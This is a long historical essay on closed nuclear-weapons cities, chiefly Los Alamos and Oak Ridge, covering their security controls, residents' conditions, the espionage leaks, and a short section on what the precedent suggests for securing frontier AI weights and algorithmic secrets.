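# Closed Secret Cities and Isolated Weapons Research Communities

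## What an isolated research community is and why states build them

An isolated research community, or enclave, is a settlement where a state houses researchers next to their laboratory and controls who enters, who leaves and what residents may tell anyone else. The well-known examples come from nuclear weapons programs. The United States ran its wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, this way. The Soviet Union built ten closed nuclear cities, including Sarov, and China had a base in Qinghai province.

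A closed city is a town that outsiders need a permit to enter. In some periods, residents also needed one to leave. Since 1992, the Russian legal form has been the ZATO (the Russian initials of "closed administrative-territorial formation"). *Features of the Legal Status of an Individuals on the Territory* (Nudnenko, 2025) explains that this status restricts residents' constitutional rights. Not every closed city is a research town. *Russia's Closed Cities as Tourist Destinations* (Aftergood, 2011) relays a count of 42 ZATOs, which belonged to the defense ministry, the state nuclear corporation and the space agency.

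All of these places exist to deal with the same practical problem, which is that thousands of people have to share a secret. It can get out through a document, a conversation, or the memory of someone who quits, and nuclear history has a case of each. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history of security in the American bomb program, describes the first two. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago dismissed several employees whom a Soviet agent had cultivated. One of them, a reserve officer, took highly classified material to a posting in northern Canada, where it sat in his baggage. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, a scientist met Soviet consulate officials and told them about the reactor work, some chemistry and the British scientists who had just arrived.

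Gernot Zippe is an example of the third route. An Austrian engineer, he worked on uranium centrifuges in the Soviet Union after the war, then went home and patented a design in the West. An engineer can carry a design like that across a border in memory, without any documents. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by Bukharin, quotes the chief Soviet centrifuge designer, who considered the patent plagiarism. The Soviet government kept quiet because a complaint would have revealed that its plants were using centrifuges.

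An enclave is an attempt to close all three routes at once. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's history, the American project leaders also hoped secrecy would keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons at all, avoid spurring the Germans into a faster program, prevent sabotage, and make the bomb's use as surprising as possible. Hiding a project's existence takes different tools from hiding how the device works.

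States also built these communities for reasons that had little to do with spies. According to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who became director of Los Alamos, wanted a single laboratory because bomb research was scattered over half a dozen universities and he saw no other way to coordinate it. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime science office in Washington, valued secrecy partly "as a form of human control", Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

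### Six controls

The phrase "secret city" calls up a fence. The fence is one of six controls, and a state can use most of them without the others:

1. remote location
2. a guarded perimeter
3. limits on movement
4. limits on communication
5. compartmentalization
6. selection of staff

A remote location makes a site hard to find and keeps away journalists and politicians as well as spies. Soviet planners put their plants in dense forest deep inside the country and left the towns off maps. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, asked to move the first plutonium plant to a lakeside because steam from its cooling towers would have revealed it at the original site. These measures did not hide the plants from overhead cameras. By 1965, Bukharin writes, American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced plutonium or enriched uranium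 for weapons.

American intelligence knew much less about what went on inside the Soviet sites than about where they were. In 1964, American analysts judged significant centrifuge enrichment unlikely, although a complete industrial centrifuge plant was running at Novouralsk that year. Other controls kept the technology hidden even though remoteness had failed to hide the buildings. Remoteness can even attract attention. When the contractor Du Pont looked for housing for thousands of workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, the rumors and hostile newspaper comment grew bad enough that Army officers toured the local service clubs to calm people.

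A guarded perimeter protects against theft and outside sabotage by keeping strangers away from papers and machinery and making it harder for insiders to carry either out. But anyone with a pass can go through it. When somebody drove nails into the power cables of a uranium plant under construction in Tennessee, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* notes that Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the two physicists who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other, both worked inside the fence at Los Alamos.

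A perimeter can also enclose only a workplace, as in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed and guarded workspace for highly classified material. Its staff leave at the end of the day, so the perimeter does not contain what they remember.

Limits on movement apply to workers even when they are off duty. They make it harder to defect or to meet a foreign handler. They also reduce brain drain, the departure of trained specialists, which governments fear most when the specialists leave for a foreign weapons program. In the first years of the Soviet nuclear cities, residents could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency.

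Such limits mostly delay disclosure. The Soviet government kept its German and Austrian specialists away from direct weapons work and required a two-year cooling-off period before they went home. Even so, Bukharin reports, the returning Germans gave the West much of its initial data on the project's sites, people and technical directions.

Limits on communication apply to letters, telephone calls, scientific publications and the press. They guard against careless talk and against anyone discovering the project by reading newspapers. In June 1943, the U.S. Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. American censors eventually reviewed some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines.

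Censorship can draw attention to a secret because people notice silence. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred that an American bomb program existed when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. Censorship officials argued that a complete blackout around the Tennessee and Washington sites would draw more attention than a trickle of harmless local news, and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American program, known as the Manhattan Project, gave way. Censors can also do little to stop people from talking in person.

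Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. It limits the damage from a leak by reducing what any one person can give away. The Army broke up plant blueprints before distributing them, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers so that nobody could guess the purpose. The weakness is that some people have to put the pieces together, and they are usually the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

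Keeping researchers from sharing what they knew also had drawbacks, and the participants never agreed how serious they were. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that the bomb could have come eighteen months sooner had researchers been free to combine their knowledge. Groves believed that the rule raised efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". Neither man was neutral, and Szilard's figure is a guess that can't be tested. James Franck, another project physicist, may be the better witness because he conceded part of the other side's case. He said in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but added that it had wasted a great deal of talent and time.

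Staff screening is meant to keep spies and malcontents from gaining access. Governments grant clearance, or official permission to handle secrets, after a background investigation. For the Manhattan Project, this often took several weeks, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), and the FBI sometimes contacted relatives and former employers.

A security clearance investigation examines a person's past, so it is little help in predicting whether he will change his mind later. Officials also override its findings when talent is scarce. In 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections. Groves read the file and ordered the clearance anyway because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

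Officials sometimes used much cruder tests that had no clear connection to loyalty. The historian Kate Brown said in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2017) that getting a clearance at Hanford in practice required being white, and that the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, refused to hire local Bashkirs and Tatars.

Together, the controls also greatly reduce public scrutiny, though this was not an official aim. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes this as secrecy's one overwhelming advantage, since it let the project's leaders make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Most members of Congress voted money for a program they had never heard of. Officials briefed party leaders, three from the House and a handful of senators, only in the first half of 1944, when the program's estimated needs for a single year had reached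 $600 million.

This was useful to military leaders who wanted quick results, but bad for the people living downwind. Brown estimates that Hanford and Mayak each released about 350 million curies of radioactivity, several times her figure for Chernobyl, and that most of it escaped during routine operation rather than in accidents. She found no whistleblower at Hanford before the 1980s.

### What residents get, and who can refuse

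People put up with these controls in return for benefits. Brown found that working-class families in both Richland, the town attached to Hanford, and Ozersk, the closed city attached to Mayak, got good housing, steady jobs and social standing they could not have had elsewhere. Workers in Ozersk earned about 30 percent more than other workers nearby, teachers with doctorates taught in the schools, and the shops stocked the kinds of goods available to the top leadership in Moscow. In Richland, the federal government owned the town and a corporation ran it, with no elections and no private property. Brown writes that residents "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights", where biological rights means living free of contamination.

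The value of such an offer depends heavily on what life is like outside the fence. Many of Richland's first families had come through the Depression. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* quotes a former resident of the Soviet city of Krasnoyarsk-26, who remembered overflowing shelves there in the late 1980s, when the rest of the country was queuing for food. In the 1950s, workers in the closed Soviet cities also received a bonus of half a month's salary if they agreed to spend their vacation inside.

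Scientists also wanted other things, chiefly interesting work and a cause. Bukharin thinks that much of the Soviet secrecy regime depended on fear of punishment, but that real patriotism and a sense of purpose strengthened it. Amenities may not make up for disappointing work. The American physicist Edward Condon spent about a month at Los Alamos, found the security policy morbidly depressing, and decided he would be more use to the war effort back at Westinghouse.

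Condon was fully a volunteer because he could leave. A resident of Sarov in 1950 had a salary and privileges but needed the security director's approval for any trip, and is better described as an employee who could not easily leave. Prisoners had the least freedom. At least 15 Gulag camps, holding about 100,000 people, supported the building of the Soviet nuclear sites. The security services avoided sending convicts whose sentences were about to expire, because they would soon be free to talk. When the construction ended, the prisoners served out their terms in the remote Vorkuta camps.

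All of these people could be within a few miles of one another, so it matters whose experience a claim about "life in the closed cities" describes. According to the Wilson Center's account of Brown's work, most residents were content with the exchange, and Ozersk voted to keep its fences and guards after the Soviet Union collapsed. This is good evidence about the residents who had the apartments and the full shops, but not about the soldiers and prisoners who, Brown found, dug trenches in radioactive ground so that the permanent staff would not have to.

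### Four questions for comparing the cases

Enclaves differ too much for a verdict on secret cities in general to be worth having. Four questions make them comparable.

The first is which of the six controls applied, to whom and for how long. The second is what the state offered in return, compared with what the same people could have had elsewhere.

The third question is what leaked and, equally important, when the leak was discovered. An absence of known leaks is weak evidence of tight security. American counterintelligence broke up the Soviet contacts at Berkeley and Chicago during the war, but did not learn of the espionage at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945. On the evidence available in early 1945, Los Alamos, the most isolated of the three laboratories, would have looked the most secure.

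The last question is what happened to output and morale. It is the hardest of the four to answer because no state ran a comparable open program alongside its secret one. A successful bomb shows that isolation did not prevent success, but it doesn't show that isolation helped.

### Why the precedent comes up for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. A trained model is stored as model weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training models better or more cheaply, and a person can carry them in memory. Both can leak by much the same routes as older secrets. Someone can take weights as they would a document, and can reveal algorithmic secrets in conversation or bring them to a new job. Better computer security helps protect the file but does much less to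 stop an engineer from sharing what they know, so the weapons towns may be relevant to frontier AI.

Two more terms recur in this debate. SL5 is the highest of five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights by the research organization RAND. It means security that would withstand the most capable state attackers. A centralized AGI project would be a single effort, run or controlled by a government, to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Some proposals would move frontier AI development into secure government sites.

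Other proposals borrow from nuclear policy without requiring a closed town. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would treat AI as the United States already treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, with official hazard levels and independent examiners inside the companies. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Two old weapons laboratories in New Mexico, Los Alamos and Sandia, are to lead 13 projects in the Department of Energy's $5 billion Genesis Mission, as Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. These projects apply AI to fields such as fusion and nuclear fuel and do not involve isolating the people who build frontier models.

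Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but it still had to find uranium and build plants like the one at Ozersk before it had a weapon. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, however, already has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Algorithmic secrets are more like a bomb design, because whoever receives them must still pay to train a model.

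## Los Alamos, 1943 to 1957

Los Alamos stands on a mesa in northern New Mexico, about 35 miles by road from Santa Fe. In the autumn of 1942 a boys' boarding school occupied the site, and the Army expected to put about 300 people there. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973) gives the population as 5,675 by the end of 1944 and about 8,200 a year later. That miscalculation caused many of the problems in daily life there.

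### A hard fence and open discussion

The Army considered five sites in New Mexico. Its engineers wanted a large proving ground, winters mild enough for outdoor work, few people within 100 miles, and a location far from either coast, since an enemy attack still seemed possible. The Army chose Los Alamos over Jemez Springs, the next-best candidate, partly because the federal government already owned 46,667 of the roughly 54,000 acres required, and partly because guards could easily control access to a mesa.

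The planners also hoped that remoteness would keep the staff from leaking secrets by accident. Physicists in Berkeley or Chicago had dinner with other physicists, and a secret could spread unintentionally through the profession in those conversations. On the mesa, the staff would mostly have each other to talk to.

It was harder to decide what the scientists could tell each other. The Army usually compartmentalized information, and many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted had already worked under that system in other war research and intensely disliked it. They expected unforeseeable problems that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to work on together. The bomb also had to be ready by the time the plants had made enough uranium or plutonium for it.

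Under an agreement between Groves and Oppenheimer, isolation from the outside largely replaced compartmentalization for the scientists. Researchers could talk freely inside the laboratory, and in return they accepted tighter limits on outside contact than the Army might otherwise have imposed. Oppenheimer took charge of security among the scientists, with an intelligence officer to advise him, so that no soldier could forbid them to discuss their work with each other.

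The clearest product of this bargain was the colloquium, a weekly meeting at which the staff heard about the whole laboratory's progress. Anyone who attended regularly would have a fairly complete picture of the bomb. When Groves complained about this, Oppenheimer answered that the meetings were good for morale. According to the Department of Energy, they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians and other workers. Speakers also left out some exact figures, as well as details that had military importance but little scientific interest.

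Open discussion did not extend beyond the laboratory. Groves forbade discussion of the other sites' production schedules, although Los Alamos could not plan without them. In the summer of 1943 Los Alamos received contradictory estimates, and its governing board complained that it could not schedule the laboratory's work and that needless delays would follow. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November. The board's complaint is better evidence of how secrecy hindered the work than Szilard's figure of eighteen months, because the board complained at the time about specific missing information.

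### Why the scientists never wore uniforms

Groves had wanted more control than this. He first planned a military laboratory with the scientists as commissioned officers, and Oppenheimer agreed. Seidel, in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, describes how the plan failed. On January 30, 1943, Oppenheimer met several physicists he hoped to recruit or consult at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Robert Bacher, who was on leave from Cornell to work on radar, asked him who would have final authority over the laboratory. Bacher recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him" and that the answer horrified the group.

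Bacher and Isidor Rabi, the deputy director of the radar laboratory at MIT, thought that Army control would cause friction and hurt morale. Their main objection was that the whole laboratory would have to obey any order from a superior officer and so would lose its scientific independence. Oppenheimer warned Washington that physicists would stick together on this, and that men who had already agreed to come might change their minds.

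Groves gave way and let the laboratory start as a civilian one. The scientists would take commissions when dangerous weapons work began, no earlier than January 1, 1944. Bacher accepted a job and submitted his resignation at the same time, effective the day the laboratory became military. Groves never raised the matter again.

Scientists could get these terms because they were scarce and could still refuse to come. Of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit, only 15 came. Some of the other 18 wanted to go, or might have, but their employers wouldn't release them. Ernest Lawrence kept one at Berkeley, for example. The 18 therefore shouldn't all be counted as objecting to isolation.

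### Restrictions on residents

Travel restrictions caused the most resentment. From the spring of 1943, residents could not leave a limited area around the town or see anyone they knew outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Nobody was satisfied with the definition of an emergency, although a few people thought the rules too lenient. Anyone who ran into a friend outside the project had to give the security force a detailed report, according to *Living at Los Alamos*, a short history of the town.

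In August 1944 the authorities relaxed these rules to let soldiers working in the laboratory visit their families on furlough. That autumn they eased the restrictions on everyone else, to general relief. Accounts differ on how much freedom this gave people. According to the Department of Energy, residents could visit the surrounding country, but Santa Fe and Albuquerque were still out of bounds. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Recreation and Leisure at Los Alamos* (2017), Rebecca Diven, who worked with plutonium, recalls getting one day a month to shop in Santa Fe. Officials may have made exceptions for errands, since Diven said you couldn't buy a spool of thread on the mesa.

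Enforcement was uneven as well. Edward Wilder, a junior naval officer working on explosives, did not qualify for family housing, and his orders required his wife to live at least 100 miles away. In an account printed with Truslow's history, he says she came anyway in June 1944. The couple soon moved to Bandelier National Monument, 14 miles from the laboratory, and project officials let them live there until the end of the war.

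Mail censorship began in December 1943, about eight months after the laboratory opened. Groves claimed in his memoir that the scientists had asked for it. McClenahan quotes his account in *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*. According to Groves, a rumor spread that someone was secretly opening letters. He investigated and found nothing, but by then some of "the more thoughtful members of the laboratory" wanted an official system. The account suits Groves, but Truslow gives much the same sequence and adds that Oppenheimer approved the measure.

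Residents left outgoing letters unsealed. A censor read each one and either sealed and sent it or returned it to the writer, so that the recipient would not know about the censorship. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018) lists the forbidden subjects: any location more precise than New Mexico, the names and professions of colleagues, the nature of the work, and the number of people at the site.

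Censors also read incoming mail, but Oppenheimer had insisted that they not cut it. When the physicist Bob Carter got a letter from his mother with large pieces missing, he took it to Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer marched him to the security officer and told the officer never to do it again, but the missing pieces had already been thrown away.

Residents wrote and received letters throughout the war. They could also send telegrams, all of which the security office reviewed, and make long-distance telephone calls, some of which it monitored. Some popular accounts give the mistaken impression that residents had no contact with the outside world, perhaps because they were banned from seeing relatives in person or because telephones were scarce. *Living at Los Alamos* reports one line at the beginning of 1943 and only three until 1945.

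Everyone in the town aged six or older had a pass. Dolores Heaton, who grew up there, said parents could keep a child at home just by taking the pass away. A second fence, more than nine feet high and lit by 159 floodlights, surrounded the laboratory's Technical Area. The Army fitted this fence with a vibration alarm, but wind set it off so often that the guards stopped using it after January 1945.

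People undermined the physical security without meaning any harm. Nightly patrols confiscated about thirty unlocked documents a week. The laboratory's leaders worried that such carelessness would give the Army an excuse to take over security inside as well. In an interview quoted in *Guarding Science* (Piccolo, 2022), the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the outer fence had holes big enough to walk through. He liked to keep leaving through the gate and coming back through a hole until the sergeant noticed that he had gone out several times without ever coming in.

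### What the Army offered

Pay was not much of an attraction. The laboratory paid some scientists on a government scale based on their degrees and years of experience. It paid others roughly what they had earned before, on the principle of "no loss, no gain", with an adjustment for academics who were used to a ten-month year. Men from industry therefore earned more than professors doing similar work. Technicians often earned more than young scientists because the laboratory had to hire them at market rates. Officials did not approve a system of raises until February 1944, so nobody could get a promotion in the first year.

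Living at Los Alamos was cheap. Rent for family housing depended mainly on salary and ranged from $5 a month for the lowest-paid to $67 for anyone earning more than $6,000 a year. A single dormitory room cost $13. In 1944 the Army estimated that utilities cost it three to five times what it charged. It did not raise the charges, partly because it thought an increase would cause unrest and partly because cheap housing helped it recruit.

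Residents also got free schools and free medical care, though hospital patients paid a dollar a day for food. Married scientists could bring their families, which the Science History Institute's *Life on ‘The Mesa’* describes as key to recruiting them. The Army encouraged wives to take jobs because workers who already lived there needed no extra housing. It provided a nursery school, and buses brought women from nearby pueblos to work as maids. Each family's ration of maid service depended partly on how many hours the wife worked.

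Army planners had prepared for industrial accidents but not for young couples having children. In June 1944 the project's medical chief reported that about a fifth of the married women were pregnant and that the hospital had become dangerously small. Groves wanted Oppenheimer to do something about the births, but Oppenheimer, whose own wife was pregnant, declined.

Housing was worse, because the working population doubled about every nine months and builders never caught up. Twice the laboratory had to put people in a lodge 14 miles away. The newer homes were cheaper and flimsier, and their residents resented those who had arrived first. Only the old school's buildings had bathtubs, so people called their street Bathtub Row. Water was so short that residents checked a gauge on the tank to see whether they could bathe. The official working week was six days of eight hours, but many research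 groups worked much longer. The Science History Institute gives 12 to 14 hours as a typical day.

Enlisted men lived under many of the same restrictions but had fewer privileges. They could not have family housing, and until August 1944 security rules kept married men from visiting their wives. For a time a fence separated soldiers and construction workers from the rest of the town. In the evenings they needed an invitation to enter the civilian area, while civilians could cross to the soldiers' side for movies. According to Truslow, the Army soon ended the segregation but "a natural resentment arose from which the Project never recovered".

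### Morale and output

Memories of the place vary. One early resident quoted in *Living at Los Alamos* felt watched on every trip to Santa Fe, as if security men were waiting for a mistake. The physicist Darragh Nagle thought censorship was natural in wartime and did not much mind it. Elsie McMillan, a physicist's wife, remembered being "deathly tired" and drinking heavily at parties to escape her doubts about the work. Diven could ski before breakfast and thought it was heaven.

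Many of these recollections date from long afterwards, when people knew that the project had worked and that they had been part of something famous, which probably makes the memories kinder. Still, senior scientists were often eager to join at the time, which is consistent with their favorable recollections. The laboratory had much more trouble finding technicians and office staff. A physicist could learn what the job was before accepting it, but recruiters had to ask a machinist or a secretary to move to an unnamed place for an unexplained purpose, and those people had less reason to put up with the isolation.

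In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, Feynman said the Army had assigned clever young soldiers to run calculations on IBM punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. The work went slowly. When Feynman took charge, Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to explain the project to the soldiers. They grew excited, invented better methods and worked through the night without supervision. By Feynman's count, they finished nine problems in the next three months, compared with three in the previous nine months.

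This ninefold increase in speed comes from an anecdote that a gifted storyteller told three decades later. Besides being told the purpose of their work, the soldiers had a new leader and nine months of practice, and they learned to run several problems through the machines at once. They probably worked faster because they knew the purpose, which may also have helped them find these methods, but nobody can say how much of the gain came from it. Groves and Oppenheimer had agreed to keep workers of this kind out of the colloquium, so compartmentalization still applied to them long after it had stopped applying to the scientists.

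The laboratory as a whole worked quickly. Oppenheimer reached New Mexico in March 1943, and his staff tested a plutonium bomb 28 months later, on July 16, 1945. The scientists had a great deal of money and a war to win, and either might have been enough to overcome the drawbacks of isolation.

At least one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left because he no longer believed in the project's purpose. Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its program, and he asked to go home. He wrote in a 1985 essay that security officers produced a file accusing him of being a spy, and that he could show most of it was false. They let him leave that December on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

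Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to quit the bomb project on moral grounds. If true, this suggests that most of the staff were willing to continue. But he had to hide his reasons, so they could not sway his colleagues, and anyone else who left under the same condition would be hard to find in the records.

Scientists at Los Alamos were also less free to discuss what the government should do with the bomb than how to build it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent a copy to the physicist Edward Teller at Los Alamos and asked him to collect signatures. Teller first consulted Oppenheimer, who, by Teller's later account, told him that scientists should not use their prestige to make political statements.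 Teller did not circulate the petition.

The Chicago petition went to Washington through Army channels. Groves held it until August 1, five days before the attack on Hiroshima, and Truman apparently never saw it. Most of the Los Alamos staff never had a chance to sign, so the lack of signatures from there is little evidence of opinion at the laboratory. The physicist Robert Wilson did recall organizing a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for the world. Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it, then came and spoke.

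### Four spies

Historians now know of four people who spied for the Soviet Union from inside the wartime laboratory. Much of what they passed concerned implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives from every side.

| Spy | Work at Los Alamos | How information got out | When investigators found him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | Theory of implosion | Met the courier Harry Gold near Boston in February 1945 and in Santa Fe that June and September | 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables; he confessed in January 1950 |
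| Theodore Hall, physicist | Implosion experiments | Offered his help to Soviet agents in New York in October 1944; later met couriers in New Mexico | 1950, from the cables; prosecutors never charged him |
| David Greenglass, Army machinist | A shop that made molds for the explosive charges | Gave sketches and notes to Julius Rosenberg in New York in January 1945 and to Gold in Albuquerque that June | 1950, after Gold confessed |
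| Oscar Seborer, Army engineer | Electronics, including work on detonators | Unknown | 1955, from FBI informants, after he had moved to the Soviet bloc |

The public learned about Hall only in the mid-1990s, when the government released the cables. Seborer was unknown until the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes named him in 2019. It is still unclear what he handed over, so the list may be incomplete and the total damage is hard to assess. As far as anyone knows, Fuchs did the most harm, because Soviet designers used his description of the plutonium bomb to build their first bomb.

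Oppenheimer's insistence on open discussion does little to explain the leaks by Fuchs and Greenglass, though it may help explain Hall's. Fuchs was working on the theory of implosion and would have known a great deal about it under almost any rules. The colloquium excluded machinists like Greenglass, who sketched what he saw in his own shop. Hall was 18 when he arrived, and in a strictly divided laboratory such a junior scientist might have known little beyond his own experiment.

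The controls on communication did little to stop the three men whose methods are known, because they could meet a courier in person instead of sending secrets by mail or telephone. Hall went to New York in the same season that the laboratory eased its travel rules, and Fuchs met Gold near Boston a few months later. Stricter rules on leave would have made such meetings harder, but they would also have brought back the restriction that residents hated most, and scientists would still have traveled for work.

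Security officers at Los Alamos did not catch any of the four spies. Soviet cables that American codebreakers decrypted after the war showed that there had been a spy there, and led investigators to Fuchs in 1949. Soviet intelligence had made the mistake of having one courier, Gold, meet both Fuchs and Greenglass on the same trip, so when Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, he could lead it to Greenglass. Better compartmentalization of couriers might have protected Greenglass for longer.

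### Exodus, recovery and the open gate

When the war ended in August 1945, people lost a reason to accept life on the mesa. Oppenheimer left that October, and many senior scientists went back to their universities. His successor, the physicist Norris Bradbury, did not know whether the laboratory had a future, because Congress had not decided who would control atomic energy. That winter the water line froze, and trucks had to haul water up to the mesa.

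According to Truslow's figures, the Special Engineer Detachment, which supplied many of the laboratory's junior scientists and technicians, shrank from 1,823 men in October 1945 to 403 in June 1946. Replacements brought it back to about 800 by the end of the year. The town kept growing and reached about 10,000 people, mainly because civilians with families replaced soldiers without them, so a town's population is a bad guide to the strength of its laboratory.

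The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over Los Alamos from the Army in January 1947. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, treats the revival of Los Alamos as part of that year's work. The Army had already started some of the repairs. It had hired a company to run the town and planned 300 permanent homes of stucco and concrete block, along with 240 houses shipped from a base in Missouri. Bradbury built up a permanent staff and brought back wartime leaders such as Teller and Hans Bethe as consultants. In 1948 the laboratory successfully tested new bomb designs in the Pacific.

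In peacetime, the Commission wanted people to make careers at Los Alamos, so it had to provide good houses and let them lead fairly normal lives. Mail censorship ended shortly after the war. Residents could travel freely, invite guests, and take photographs in town. The gates stayed, but civilian guards replaced the soldiers.

According to Piccolo, the Commission considered removing the gates in the early 1950s but held back while the laboratory was developing the hydrogen bomb. It eventually decided that guarding a whole town cost too much. Some residents objected, citing the safety of "children and grandmothers". The town opened to the public on February 18, 1957, but the laboratory kept its own fences and badges.

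## Oak Ridge: a closed town whose workers did not know the product

Oak Ridge, in the hills of eastern Tennessee, produced the enriched uranium for the first of the bombs that Los Alamos designed. Natural uranium contains very little of the form a bomb needs, and separating out that form took factories rather than a laboratory. The Army kept most people at Oak Ridge from knowing that there was a bomb, whereas scientists at Los Alamos could discuss the whole bomb inside the fence.

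The Army planned Oak Ridge for 13,000 people. By 1945 it had more than 75,000, according to the National Park Service, whose figure is the usual one. The Department of Energy gives 61,000 for the summer of 1945, with nearly 45,000 in the town itself and the rest in temporary housing nearby. By either count, Oak Ridge was several times the size of Los Alamos.

About 3,000 people lived on the land before the Army paid them and quickly moved them off without telling them why. *Inside Oak Ridge, birthplace of the atomic bomb*, based on a New Republic reporter's visit soon after the war, reports that the former residents could get passes once a year, on Decoration Day, to tend their family graves.

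### Working without knowing

Each worker signed a secrecy pledge and wore a badge showing a photograph, job title and clearance level. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, construction workers and junior engineers across the project generally had red or blue badges and learned only what their own jobs required. The senior scientists who knew the project's purpose wore white badges.

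Oak Ridge had seven gates. A teaching unit by Teach TN History reports that by the beginning of 1945 the Army had 4,900 civilian guards, 740 military policemen and more than 400 civilian policemen there. It gives a ratio of 14 police per 1,000 residents, which must exclude the civilian guards, compared with 1.6 in other southern cities of similar size. Most of the trouble they dealt with was public drunkenness, because bootleggers kept getting into the officially dry town.

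Y-12, the plant that separated uranium with huge magnets, shows how compartmentalization worked on the shop floor. Each separating machine, called a calutron, needed an operator to watch a panel of dials and turn knobs to keep the readings in range. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the plant, hired young women for this, many of them straight out of high school. According to Explore Oak Ridge's *Who Were the Calutron Girls of Oak Ridge*, one of them, Gladys Owens, remembered her manager saying that he could train them to do the work but "cannot tell you what you are doing". When Owens returned in 2004, nearly sixty years later, she told Smith, the plant's historian, that she had never found out what her job was, and asked him to show her.

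Other jobs made even less sense to the people doing them. On a 1947 radio program, a laundry worker named Mary Anne Bufard said she had spent her days holding clean uniforms up to an instrument and sending back any that made it click. She was checking them for radiation, but nobody told her until after the bombing of Hiroshima. Bill Ragan, who worked at another of the uranium plants, spent three years watching the hand of a dial go from zero to 100, turning a valve, and watching it again.

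Owens could have told a foreign agent little more than how to turn some knobs, but the Army watched her and her neighbors anyway. The Marginalian (2013), drawing on a book by the journalist Denise Kiernan, says the authorities recruited women to report other women's breaches of security, and the local newspaper could not print anyone's name. The surveillance extended to private life. The Daily Beast's *The Girls of the Manhattan Project* describes a stranger knocking on the window of a parked car where Dot, a teenage technician, was sitting with a maintenance man, and asking whether she was all right. The next day, the maintenance man's boss told her she would not be going out with him again.

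Workers could still notice things, so managers gave them cover stories. One story at Y-12 was that the plant made a gasoline catalyst to extend the range of bombers. Some residents thought Oak Ridge made synthetic rubber, and according to one rumor it was a model socialist community that Eleanor Roosevelt had set up. The project's security officers collected these rumors, presumably to see whether any came close to the truth.

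Personnel records could also reveal the project's work. In October 1944 the Army found that a routine monthly roster listed code numbers for soldiers' technical specialties, from which a careful reader could have worked out what kind of work the unit did. The Army moved the records to an office that handled secret organizations. The *Manhattan District History*'s volume on personnel adds that the Army tracked soldiers who had left the project so that nobody would post them where an enemy might capture them.

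### The contest at Y-12

The best-known story about Oak Ridge is about a production race between the young operators and a team of scientists. It comes mainly from Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw the building and running of the plants, and ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes his account.

Nichols had worried that running the plant might take hundreds or thousands of PhDs. Whenever a new unit started up, the physicist Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory had developed the process, put his own team on the controls until they learned to operate it. Tennessee Eastman then trained the women to take over. After several units were running, Nichols told Lawrence that the women were outproducing his PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy. They checked the figures and Nichols was right, so Lawrence said his men weren't trying. Nichols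 told him to make them try, and the women still produced more.

He explained that the women "were trained like soldiers", while the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials. He also said the result greatly improved morale among the company's workers and supervisors.

Nichols was responsible for the plant and had pushed for the contest, so he was not a neutral witness. His account gives no production figures, and later versions differ slightly from it. The Tennessee Encyclopedia says the women beat a team at Berkeley, but in Nichols's account Lawrence's men were breaking in units at Oak Ridge. The basic result is still easy to believe. The women had practiced the job, curiosity was of little use in it, and someone else had already solved the machines' problems.

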